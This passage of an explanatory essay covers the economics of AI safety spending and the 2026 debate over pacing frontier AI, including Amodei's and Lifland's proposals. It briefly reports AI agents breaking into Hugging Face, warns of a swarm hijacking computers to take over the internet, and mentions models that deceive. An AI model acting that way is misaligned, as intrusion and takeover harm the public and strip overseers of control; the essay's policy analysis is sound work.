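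Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a single planner who sets safety spending rationally for the whole world. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures with more than one purpose. Even so, they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little even by the ordinary standards of cost-benefit analysis.

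Even a rational planner might act too late to help with AI. In the worked example, the planner makes no sacrifices for safety until about 2049. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) raises the concern that the values of AI systems could become fixed before society is willing to pay for safety.

Wealth also does little to stop rivalry. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft, a critic pointed out that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, "no matter how high consumption levels are". AI companies have a milder version of this problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading developers increasingly agree a slowdown may be needed, but that none can slow down alone without losing ground. Each would gain from a general slowdown,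 but would also gain by continuing while the others wait.

### The 2026 argument over pace

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). It also warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the letter asked for a way to slow down later and didn't call for a slowdown now (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

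This request makes sense even for someone who is unsure which model is right. The ability to slow down will be valuable if safety research turns out to work quickly and the danger is close, and it can go unused otherwise.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an immediate slowdown. He was worried by AI's growing role in building its successors, and by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei believes the risk could be greatly reduced if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability and used it to improve alignment.

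That is close to the calendar model, in which safety improves with time and must be ready before capability arrives. But Amodei adds that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive much, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment risks. He says current models, by contrast, offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

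In his view, safety research needs both time and capable systems to study. The best time to slow down is therefore when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Slowing down earlier wastes time, while moving quickly after that point gives up the opportunity to learn. This is a better model of AI safety research than one in which progress depends only on time, but it requires developers to recognise the right level when they reach it.

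A delay has downsides, but they look small if only survival counts. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, holding technology at today's level for two years would add about 0.2% to the total hazard. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and would end every other danger as soon as it arrived safely. A two-year delay would then improve humanity's overall chances if it cut the AI risk to below about 9.8%. Two years of safety research would very likely achieve that, unless the delay itself created new dangers.

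This calculation leaves out the people who would benefit from AI in the meantime. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. The calculation also assumes that everybody slows down.

Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports export restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. But he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the year or two he hopes to gain. Unless the lead grows, most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China.

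Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require international coordination. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

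He and Amodei both assume that time makes AI safer, but they disagree about how much is needed. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei). He claims that the risk depends on people's choices, which directly rejects the comparison to Russian roulette with fixed odds. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (thezvi).

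Lifland also estimates how much time particular measures would buy. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| New models wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build better ones | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| The same with a 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

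Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation. Even a 90-day wait would gain less than half of the shorter of the delays he hopes for. Lifland estimates, using a model, that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low.

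According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown on different grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This treats another country getting ahead as the main danger. If that is right, slowing everyone equally does no harm, but slowing only one side could be disastrous. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Neither objection depends on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that a faster world is safer.

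The letter's signatories had anticipated part of this disagreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument that no company or country can slow things down alone. If both countries joined a slowdown and could verify it, their relative positions would change little, but verification would need tools that the signatories say don't yet exist.
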